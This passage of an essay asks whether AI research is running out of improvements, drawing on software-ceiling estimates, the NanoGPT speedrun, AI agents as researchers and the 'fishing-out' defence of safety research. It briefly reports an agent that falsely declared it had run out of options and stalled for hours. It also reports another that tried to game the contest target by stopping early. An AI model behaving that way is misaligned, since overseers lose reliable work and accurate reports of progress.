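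The same-ceiling thesis is certainly true for this exponent, because no order of discoveries could have brought it below 9/4. The field reached that ceiling in early October, but nobody knew it was the ceiling for about seven weeks. Any lead a group had gained by improving the laser method early was gone by then, unless its ideas had helped somebody find the new approach.

Even so, the theorem doesn't set a ceiling on AI, because it covers only exact multiplication, and developers can also save computation by using smaller matrices or accepting rougher answers. Maier points out that the result won't change practical computing, because the exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, not how fast a program runs on a particular chip. Nobody has proved a comparable lower limit on the computation needed to train a capable AI system.

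### Estimates for AI as a whole

Without such a proof, people have to estimate the ceiling. The research organisation Forethought has published two estimates. Both use human learning as a reference point and rely on a figure of about 10^24 calculations for a person's lifetime of learning.

For the first estimate, Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 calculations to train. If each of these were as useful as one in the brain, software would have to improve by 5 orders of magnitude to match human learning. They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17, and took the midpoint of 13.

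Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts from the point when AI can do all AI research by itself. They assumed that training such an AI would take 10^28 calculations, four orders of magnitude more than a person needs to learn. Because both figures are uncertain, they used a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap. They also listed seven ways AI might become more efficient than human learning.

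| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Going beyond the most able humans | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
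| Better coordination than people manage through language | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the network. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one a second. By that rule, the brain gets about two million times too little data, so a smaller network with more data might do as well with far less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule may not apply to brains.

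The gains total about 4 orders of magnitude if each is at the low end of its range, and about 14 if each is at the high end. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper figure to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

Davidson and Houlden define the improvements beyond human learning as gains in what a fixed amount of computation can achieve. Such gains don't mean that somebody could eventually train the same AI with a ten-thousand-trillionth of the computation. Reducing the computation used for the same task probably has a much nearer limit, since no software will make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert.

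### How the model slows down

Forethought's model of progress depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The middle estimate is that r starts at 1.2.

To build in a ceiling, the model lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and its middle estimate is 0.3. The table shows what these figures imply, with the distance to the ceiling counted in doublings.

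| Share of the distance covered | r | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| One sixth | 1.0 | The same |
| Half | 0.6 | 15% longer |
| Three quarters | 0.3 | 62% longer |
| Nine tenths | 0.12 | 4.6 times as long |

Progress stops accelerating quite early but slows sharply only near the end. Forethought warns that this pattern of decline is an assumption, and that the real one could be gentler or harsher.

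This model has a fixed ceiling, but an early advance would still make later progress arrive sooner, contrary to the same-date thesis. Forethought uses three months as software's recent doubling time, and its middle estimate is that fully automated research would initially be eight times as fast, so software would double in about 11 days. If a discovery at that point doubled it immediately, software would reach every later level about 11 days earlier, however close that level was to the ceiling. But improvements are interchangeable in this model, as they are in Jones's equation.

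### Guesswork in the software figure

Critics argue that the calculations behind the software estimate make it look much better founded than it is, because they see little basis for its upper bounds. Forethought allows at most a 300-fold gain from better material, but critics say nothing in the paper rules out 3,000-fold or three-million-fold. They add that the known laws of physics barely limit the possible gain from a better learning algorithm.

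Davidson largely accepted the point about the limits. Some of the figures came from asking people with relevant knowledge to guess, and Davidson conceded that the range probably understates the uncertainty. But Davidson argued that the exercise contains some evidence, because the gap between AI and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller, and the search for ways to improve on the brain might have found nothing important. The paper now calls the distance to the ceiling "a massive remaining uncertainty".

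It also gives a reason to doubt the high figures: nobody has measured a gain in training efficiency nearly as large. The largest gain Forethought cites is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much less computation developers need to reach an old level of performance, not how much more performance they can get from the same computation.

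The guesswork matters less for chips, where people can calculate an upper limit from physics. For software, the critics seem right that the estimate mainly shows that the limit could be very far away. It gives little reason to prefer 13 orders of magnitude to 8 or 25.

### The cap in Cotra's 2020 forecast

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the world shows how a ceiling can seem further off in time than it is. The forecast used comparisons with biology, and Epoch AI explains that this "biological anchors" framework treats computation as the main bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed, and Cotra capped how far they could eventually reduce it.

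Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which quotes Cotra's warning that she had done "very little research" on the subject.

The error in the pace also changes when a cap takes effect. Algorithms take nearly 18 years to improve 100-fold at 30% a year, but just over four at 200%. A forecaster who expected the slower pace could cap improvement at 100-fold and think the cap would hardly matter before the late 2030s, when in fact progress would reach it in 2024.

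### A distant ceiling and the next few years

If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, it will take about 13 years to improve by 6 orders of magnitude, 27 years to improve by 13, and 34 years to improve by 16. If it instead grows tenfold a year, the highest central estimate, it will take 6, 13 and 16 years. Fully automated research could make these times much shorter.

Even in a model that includes a ceiling, the ceiling's position makes little difference at first. Suppose software improves by one order of magnitude under Forethought's middle estimates. If the ceiling started 6 orders of magnitude away, r falls from 1.2 to 1.0, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If it started 16 orders away, r falls only to about 1.13, and the next doubling is about 2% quicker than the last.

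Davidson found something similar after raising the upper bound for gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into one barely changed from about 60%. The chance of compressing more than ten years into one, which depends on the limits being far off, rose by about ten percentage points.

Davidson and colleagues note that research could slow down long before it reaches any physical limit, because of regulation or because further gains take too much work. The limits of today's methods and components may also be far closer than 13 orders of magnitude away.

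The years before the plateau therefore matter much more for an early discovery than the plateau itself. If the plateau is 27 years away and other researchers would have made the same discovery within a year, most of the effect of making it early will have ended decades before progress reaches the plateau.

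## Depletion on a fixed task: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is about as close as AI research gets to observing a single pool under controlled conditions. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. The model has about 124 million adjustable numbers, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and is trained on a public collection of web text.

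A run finishes when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). At 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The task, the target and the chips stay the same from one record to the next. The code for every record is public, so everyone can start from the best version so far.

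### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The contest began in May 2024 with a program by Karpathy that took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the contestants, reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months. It reached 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds) in March 2026 and 81.2 seconds in May. On 28 October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7.

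| Period | Time at the start | Time at the end | Average cut per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 29% |
| January to July 2025 | 3 minutes | About 3 minutes | Close to 0 |
| July to October 2025 | About 175 seconds | 140 seconds | 7% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 140 seconds | 86 seconds | 9% |
| March to May 2026 | 86 seconds | 81.2 seconds | 3% |
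| May to October 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 39% |

Two records produced most of the progress in the last period. One combined a long list of changes and cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. The other, Brunborg's, cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 put together. No other record in those 21 months cut it by as much as 10%.

The CPUs alongside the H100s had been mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints greatly improve its predictions on quotations and other passages that appear only a few times, which a model rarely learns from so few examples. Most of the total gain, though, comes from more ordinary text and short stock phrases, such as birthday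 wishes.

### The stall of 2025

In the first half of 2025, the speedrun appeared to have saturated after its 15-fold improvement, as a commenter on the post about the restart recalled.

The model of a pool with a constant find rate would have supported that impression. In that model, if each improvement speeds up training by the same percentage, a 15-fold gain in eight months followed by a 3% gain in the next six would mean that researchers had found almost everything. The remaining improvements together would have cut the three-minute training time by about a fifth of a second. Instead, training is now about 27 times faster than it was during the stall.

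A finite pool of ideas can still fit the record if people stopped searching before the ideas ran out. There is some evidence for this. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that its author came up with most of the improvements in those three months, after only six months of looking at language models in spare time. Many were simple. One gave each chip the beginnings of at least 16 different documents at every step, so that a single long document couldn't dominate what the model learned. That saved about 3 seconds. Another changed the length of a list of fewer than 100 numbers and saved about 1.5 seconds, though nobody fully understands why.

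The author attributes some of this to looking for ideas in different places. Contestants who keep applying ideas from papers tend to search where everyone else has already looked, whereas studying the model's behaviour directly can suggest something new. But nobody recorded how many people tried and failed during the stall, so we can't tell from the times alone whether ideas or effort were lacking.

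### Ideas from outside the contest

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Only about 20 of the 77 ideas originated in the contest. The others came wholly or partly from published papers and existing software.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times |
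| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times |

If every doubling of training speed counts equally, inventions account for only about 14% of the progress. Most of the gains came from fairly obvious ideas. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes added a further factor of about 1.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped to sort the records, and another judge might well categorize some of them differently.

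One of the deeper ideas was the optimiser Muon, which a contestant introduced in the third record. Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, and about a third of the later records were inventions.

The first eight months look very much like a finite pool emptying, except that the pool was a backlog of techniques others had already published. Once contestants had used most of the backlog, they had to invent more or wait for new work from outside. For example, a new version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, cut the time by 2.4% in July 2025. Polar Express, a more accurate way to do one of Muon's calculations, appeared as a paper during the stall and later saved another 0.3%.

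The contest's pool is therefore open even though its task is fixed, which gives the same-date thesis some support. If a contestant had made an unrelated discovery a few months early, PyTorch's developers would still have released the new version on the same day. An early discovery can only bring forward the improvements that depend on the contestants.

### The price of another 1%

If the pool were emptying, each further gain should take more work. Two prolific contributors estimated in retrospect that they had spent about 140 hours on six of their records, between 5 and 40 hours each. Together, the six records cut the time by 9.8%, or about 1% for every 14 hours.

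Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also estimated the effort behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. Its estimates tended to be lower than the contributors' own. Correcting for this gives about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement since January 2025, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour.

The figure excludes the work behind published ideas that contestants borrowed. It also excludes chip time, on which the two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000. One of them had also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. A better estimate of the labour could be much higher.

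The trend in the cost per 1% speedup is more informative than its level. Before January 2025, the cost was about $200, mostly because contestants were borrowing ideas, which takes about an eighth as much work per 1% as inventing them. After January 2025, the cost barely changed while training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the pool of 100 improvements, by contrast, each find takes twice as much work once half are gone. Either the contestants had used up only a small part of the remaining improvements, or something was adding new ones.

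Constant effort for each percentage improvement corresponds to a β of about zero in Jones's equation, the case in which a percentage lead lasts. But one halving is too little to establish this. With the β of 0.2 found for computer chips, the effort needed would have risen by only 15%, and these estimates are far too rough to detect that. The contributors thought that ideas were getting scarcer, but that their better tools and intuitions made up for it.

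The price also applies only to small steps. At $2,500 for each 1%, Brunborg's cut would have cost about $440,000, which is more than the estimated labour cost of about $250,000 for the whole contest up to April 2026.

### Discoveries that build on each other

Some of the records fit a pool that grows. In early 2026, one contestant added a table that gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens, which cut the time by 5.3%. According to Brunborg's list of records, three later records refined this table and together saved about 2.4%. The 39.9-second record then used a much larger table covering longer sequences. Finding the first table earlier would probably have let people start on the refinements earlier too.

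Other improvements lasted only a short time. A set of extra links between the model's layers saved 0.7%, but four records later somebody replaced it with a simpler arrangement that saved another 0.8%. After that, finding the original links a month sooner would have made no direct difference, just as the lucky optimiser no longer mattered once researchers had found a better one.

An idea's value can also change as the rest of the program changes. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, gives several examples from a version of the contest limited to optimisers. One AI model, Opus 5, set a new record by returning to a setting it had already explored, because other parts of the recipe had changed. Another, Fable 5, tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. An idea that failed can therefore start to work later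 and enter the pool, so a list of everything that works today would miss it.

### An empty pool or weak searchers

The optimiser version counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company left two AI agents to work on this version for two weeks in the spring. One used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100. The best human record was 2,990 steps, and the agents reached 2,930.

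The agents searched badly in ways unrelated to the pool, so a gain of 2% from 10,000 runs may not mean that there was little left to find. Opus repeatedly declared that it had run out of options and stopped, once for two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. GPT-5.5 spent hours adjusting the same settings and abandoned some runs before they could show a result. It took 74 hours to get from one variation on Muon to another that was nearly the same idea. Both agents relied on new ideas from human contestants to keep improving, and when the rules required every idea to be new, neither could beat the baseline.

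By August, somebody had submitted a human record of 2,600 steps, 11% fewer than the agents' earlier best. This is the strongest evidence that the pool was not empty.

Prime Intellect then tested 18 AI models in 153 runs, this time without internet access. All started from the same recipe, which took 3,290 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best result for each model, including these four.

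| AI model | Experiments | Days | Steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 2,726 |
| Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 2,920 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 3,042 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 3,232 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but removed fewer than half as many training steps. Results vary a lot between runs of the same model, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky test, or when a bug in their own code had caused the failure. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and revisited ideas that had failed earlier. One searcher's results can therefore plateau well before the pool of improvements runs out.

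Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of them similar to published methods. This is good evidence for the fishing-out argument, because when many searchers find the same improvement independently, the first to find it gains only a short lead. But the models had probably learned from much of the same literature, so they were less independent than 18 separate research groups would be.

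Agents had similar trouble with the main contest. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each started from the March record of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 to spend. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, mostly by adjusting settings. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, about 3%. These attempts came within months of the two records that cut the time by 41% and 83%, so the agents were struggling while large improvements remained to be found.

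People missed it too. The processors that Brunborg used had been idle since the start of the contest, yet contestants set nearly 100 records before anyone used them this way. It resembles the hard improvements in the earlier model, which have a large effect and a low find rate. If somebody had thought of it in January 2025, and it had worked as well with the slower program, the contest could have been far ahead for 21 months. It would have been wrong to claim then that someone else would soon have found it, even though someone eventually did.

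### A small model and a narrow target

The speedrun's results may not carry over to the models that AI companies sell, which are thousands of times larger. Muon did carry over, but other improvements work only at one size. Ideas that fail in the contest may also succeed elsewhere. Three Yale students, who set the record of 81.2 seconds, tried several optimisers that failed because a run's roughly 1,500 steps were too few for them to become useful.

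The number of people searching also changed over time. The top ten of 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up as of April 2026, so one person joining or leaving can change the pace. The public record contains only successes, which makes it impossible to calculate a find rate from the dates.

Contestants also have every reason to aim only at the target. One record saved 0.4% by ruling out impossible continuations during the final test, which doesn't help the model learn. Opus 4.8 tried to gain about half a percent by stopping at the first check where the loss reached the target, but the contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. Brunborg's table is a much more substantial idea, but it mainly helps a small model with text that somebody has written before. It could be an excellent way to reach a loss of 3.28 in a few seconds and still do little for a large model that has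 to solve new problems.

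## Whether AI research as a whole is running out of improvements

The speedrun has a public list of each improvement and the date it was found. AI research as a whole has no such list, partly because companies keep much of their work secret. Even a complete list might not show whether the pool of improvements was running out.

A pool of 100 improvements with a find rate of 0.1 a year and a pool of 1,000 with a find rate of 0.01 both start by yielding ten finds a year. After two years, researchers have found about 18 improvements in the small pool and 20 in the large one. Each total would typically vary by about four through chance alone, so nobody could tell the pools apart. After ten years the totals are 63 and 95, which is a clear difference. But a field with an endless supply and a steady ten finds a year would have 100 by then, too close to 95 to distinguish it from the large pool.

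Growing research effort makes this even harder in AI. If effort triples every year, researchers make about 52 finds in two years in the small pool and 70 in the large one. But they would also make about 53 in the large pool if effort grew only 2.4-fold a year. Estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from twofold to threefold a year, so uncertainty about effort could hide a tenfold difference in pool size.

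### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency from published models. Epoch AI describes two ways to do this. One is to choose a level of performance and track how the computation needed to reach it falls over time. The other is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on computation and release date. Both require knowing how much computation went into each model, which companies often don't disclose.

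Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They used data on hundreds of language models and found that efficiency had grown about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. With later data, the 95% range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Their model assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make their estimated pace up to nine times too fast.

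*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the progress to software. Its central estimate of software progress is sixfold a year, but one Llama family implies fourfold and another twentyfold.

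The comparison with GPT-2 avoids some of these problems because it has a fixed target. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the comparison covers only one small model and one measure of performance.

Epoch AI's tenfold figure is a judgement based on several studies. It is meant to include *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has probably improved quickly, but there is too little public data to measure a trend.

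None of these estimates shows AI running out of improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* even found that the most capable models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. That result is tentative because, in simulations, the same method often detected accelerations that weren't there. The amount of research was also growing throughout.

### The return to research

Cunningham and colleagues take this growth into account by calculating the *return to research*, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They measure effort as a combination of people and computing power, weighted by spending. Using threefold a year for both efficiency and effort gives

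ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the return under other estimates of efficiency growth if effort triples every year. The 3.5-fold figure comes from a study by Whitfill and others that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Training time to match GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 |
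| Whitfill and others | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.1 |

In Jones's equation, the return is 1/β when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, so a return of 1 means a β of 1. This puts AI between computer chips (about 0.2) and the American economy (about 3). Each 1% improvement takes more research than the last, so effort has to keep tripling for efficiency to keep tripling. If effort had stopped growing, efficiency would have risen about 12-fold over the next ten years instead of 59,000-fold.

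This is fishing out in the wider sense, but it doesn't show whether the pool is finite. Suppose a field has 60 improvements left, in six batches of ten, and each batch takes three times as much research as the one before. If effort triples every year, researchers finish one batch a year and efficiency grows steadily. The return to research stays the same for six years, until no improvements are left.

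The choice of units can also make the same progress look limited or unlimited. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. The share of apples picked, a, follows the same curve as finds from a finite pool and can't exceed 100%. But they show that this curve also fits Jones's equation if the stock of ideas is

A = [ln(1/(1 − a))]^(1/β).

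With β at 1, picking 90% of the apples gives a stock of ideas of 2.3, picking 99% gives 4.6 and picking 99.9% gives 6.9. The stock grows by the same amount each time the apples left on the tree fall to a tenth of their number, even when the tree is almost bare.

Test scores have the same ambiguity. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it can grow without limit. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point, yet makes only a tenth as many errors. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that researchers are running out of improvements.

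The return to research is more useful for estimating how long a lead lasts. If effort triples every year and efficiency grows steadily, Jones's equation implies that a 10% lead in efficiency shrinks to about 3% after one year and 1% after two.

These calculations assume steady growth, but growth may no longer be steady. Cunningham and colleagues use an efficiency estimate from 2024, before companies began running large numbers of AI coding agents. If effort is now growing fivefold a year and efficiency is still growing threefold, the return is 0.7. That could mean improvements are becoming scarcer, or only that the extra effort hasn't yet produced results.

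### Two innovations behind most of the gains

Efficiency can also appear to grow when nobody is finding anything new. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this possibility when they tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations.

They first trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the method of tracking word order. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from replacing the LSTM, they predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. A list of separately tested improvements can therefore overstate the total gain available from a pool.

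Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training computation. The transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. By contrast, undoing several improvements made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed its exponent, so those improvements save roughly the same percentage of computation at every scale.

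The other innovation that matters more at scale is a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the older rule eventually wastes more computation as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the newer rule using published formulas instead of testing it.

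The table gives their estimates for models of the size typical of 2023. The last column counts every doubling of efficiency equally.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year, which implies a return to research of 0.7 if effort tripled each year. For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

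The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the models to which Gundlach and colleagues applied the results. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. But the finding that a few innovations produced most of the gains holds despite these changes, and it fits the wide difference between small and large models.

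It also shows why measured progress can be misleading, since efficiency compared with an old design could keep growing quickly even if the pool were empty. Suppose developers find nothing new but train larger models of one modern type of transformer every year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models would stay exactly twice as efficient, showing no progress.

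### When an improvement can be found

If an idea's value depends on scale, computing power partly determines when researchers can find it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who tested such an algorithm too early, on small models, would probably discard it.

According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that worked in small models but failed in large ones. Testing ideas at a realistic scale takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and final training runs used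 the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C now stands for capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 200 does nothing until there is more computation. An early find would then leave the plateau where it was, as when the last improvement had to wait for new chips.

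Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small training runs. The improvements found so far may therefore reflect where researchers looked more than what is left to find.

### Better data

Some of the measured progress may not come from better algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could explain so large a gain, and thinks better data probably accounts for much of it.

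Developers once trained models mostly on unfiltered web pages. They now filter and mix their data carefully, pay experts to produce more data, and use AI to write examples of the tasks they want models to learn. Another method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. But that 3% excludes the computation used to train the original, and distillation helps developers catch up with the best models more than it helps them build better ones.

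The evidence is mixed. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and models trained on AI-written data, yet still find very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three. But Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably in the year before its article without much growth in training computation, an improvement that is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

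If progress comes mainly from data, a pool of ideas accounts for only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost, much like an improvement from a finite pool. But companies can keep paying for new training tasks, and AI may be able to produce many of them. An early discovery of a better way to make these tasks could help for as long as companies kept making them. Buying a dataset that someone else would soon have bought, however, gives only a short lead.

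### AI systems as researchers

AI could help researchers empty the existing pool faster, or it could add to the pool by making discoveries that lead to others. Cunningham and Shetty model the first possibility. In their version of the apple tree, AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach every branch.

Suppose there are 100 improvements and agents can find 40 of them. For the same money, agents find each of those 40 ten times as fast as people do. The table shows the average number found by agents working alone and by people working alone.

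| Budget | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 35 | 18 |
| 5 | 40 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 63 |

Agents start well ahead, but doubling their budget from 1 to 2 adds only ten finds, and they never find more than 40. A new generation of agents that could find more of the pool would produce another burst of improvements. Someone who found one of those improvements shortly before that generation appeared would have only a short lead.

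Two experiments, published in March and July 2026, fit this model. Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. It found around 20 that worked together and cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them, but did not consider them groundbreaking. In the speedrun experiments, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, estimated how much an agent could spend before people would have made more progress with the same money. The highest estimate was $3,300, for Opus 4.8.

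These results are already dated. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Fable 5 did far better than earlier agents in the optimiser contest. AI is also getting better at choosing what to try. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

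There is less evidence that AI adds to the pool. The clearest case is OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, where AI used new ideas to get past the limits of the laser method, and other researchers then built on those ideas. This shows that AI can open a new line of research, though this one has had no practical benefit for AI so far. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more such cases, because AI can help companies combine knowledge from distant fields. But in the same model, rivals replace each new product sooner when innovation is faster, which reduces the reward for radical ideas.

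An early find can matter more even if AI adds nothing to the pool. If the find improves AI, and better AI speeds up research, other improvements arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. With a return to research of 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%, based on reports from Anthropic staff that AI had made them four times as productive.

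At 9%, the feedback slows the loss of an early lead but doesn't stop it. In Jones's equation, a 10% lead would shrink to about 6% after one year instead of 3%, and to just under 4% after two years instead of 1%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, in which case the lead would shrink faster. But with a return of 2.1, as Epoch AI's tenfold estimate implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, so feedback of 9% would make a small early lead grow.

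## What the argument does and does not excuse in safety research

In safety research, the fishing-out argument is usually that somebody would have found the improvement anyway, so publishing it only empties the pool a little sooner and does little harm. This argument combines several claims, and only some of them depend on a finite pool.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Others would soon have found the improvement | Replaceability, meaning that other people are looking for the same thing |
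| Finding it now leaves less to find later | Depletion, in a finite pool or in an endless field where ideas get harder to find |
| Progress ends at the same level either way | A finite pool |
| Finding it early does little harm | What happens in the years before the plateau |

Even if the first three are true, the last may not be. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also pointed out in the comments under Conjecture's post that the argument supports only the claim that a downside is small. Nobody could reasonably use it to defend work whose sole result is more capable AI.

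### Christiano's defence of human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and in 2023 he defended that work, mainly by pointing to its benefits. More ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to train models on people's judgements, and he thought researchers had to get the basic version working first. He also gave several reasons to think the work had done little to speed up AI.

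Part of Christiano's argument was replaceability. In a passage that Conjecture quotes, he says human feedback wasn't yet important to AI companies' income because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked nearly as well. Human feedback would matter more over time, he says, but it would also become "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it.

Christiano also expected safety research in general to contribute little to total progress, for reasons that don't require a finite pool. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and extra people working at the same time bring diminishing returns.

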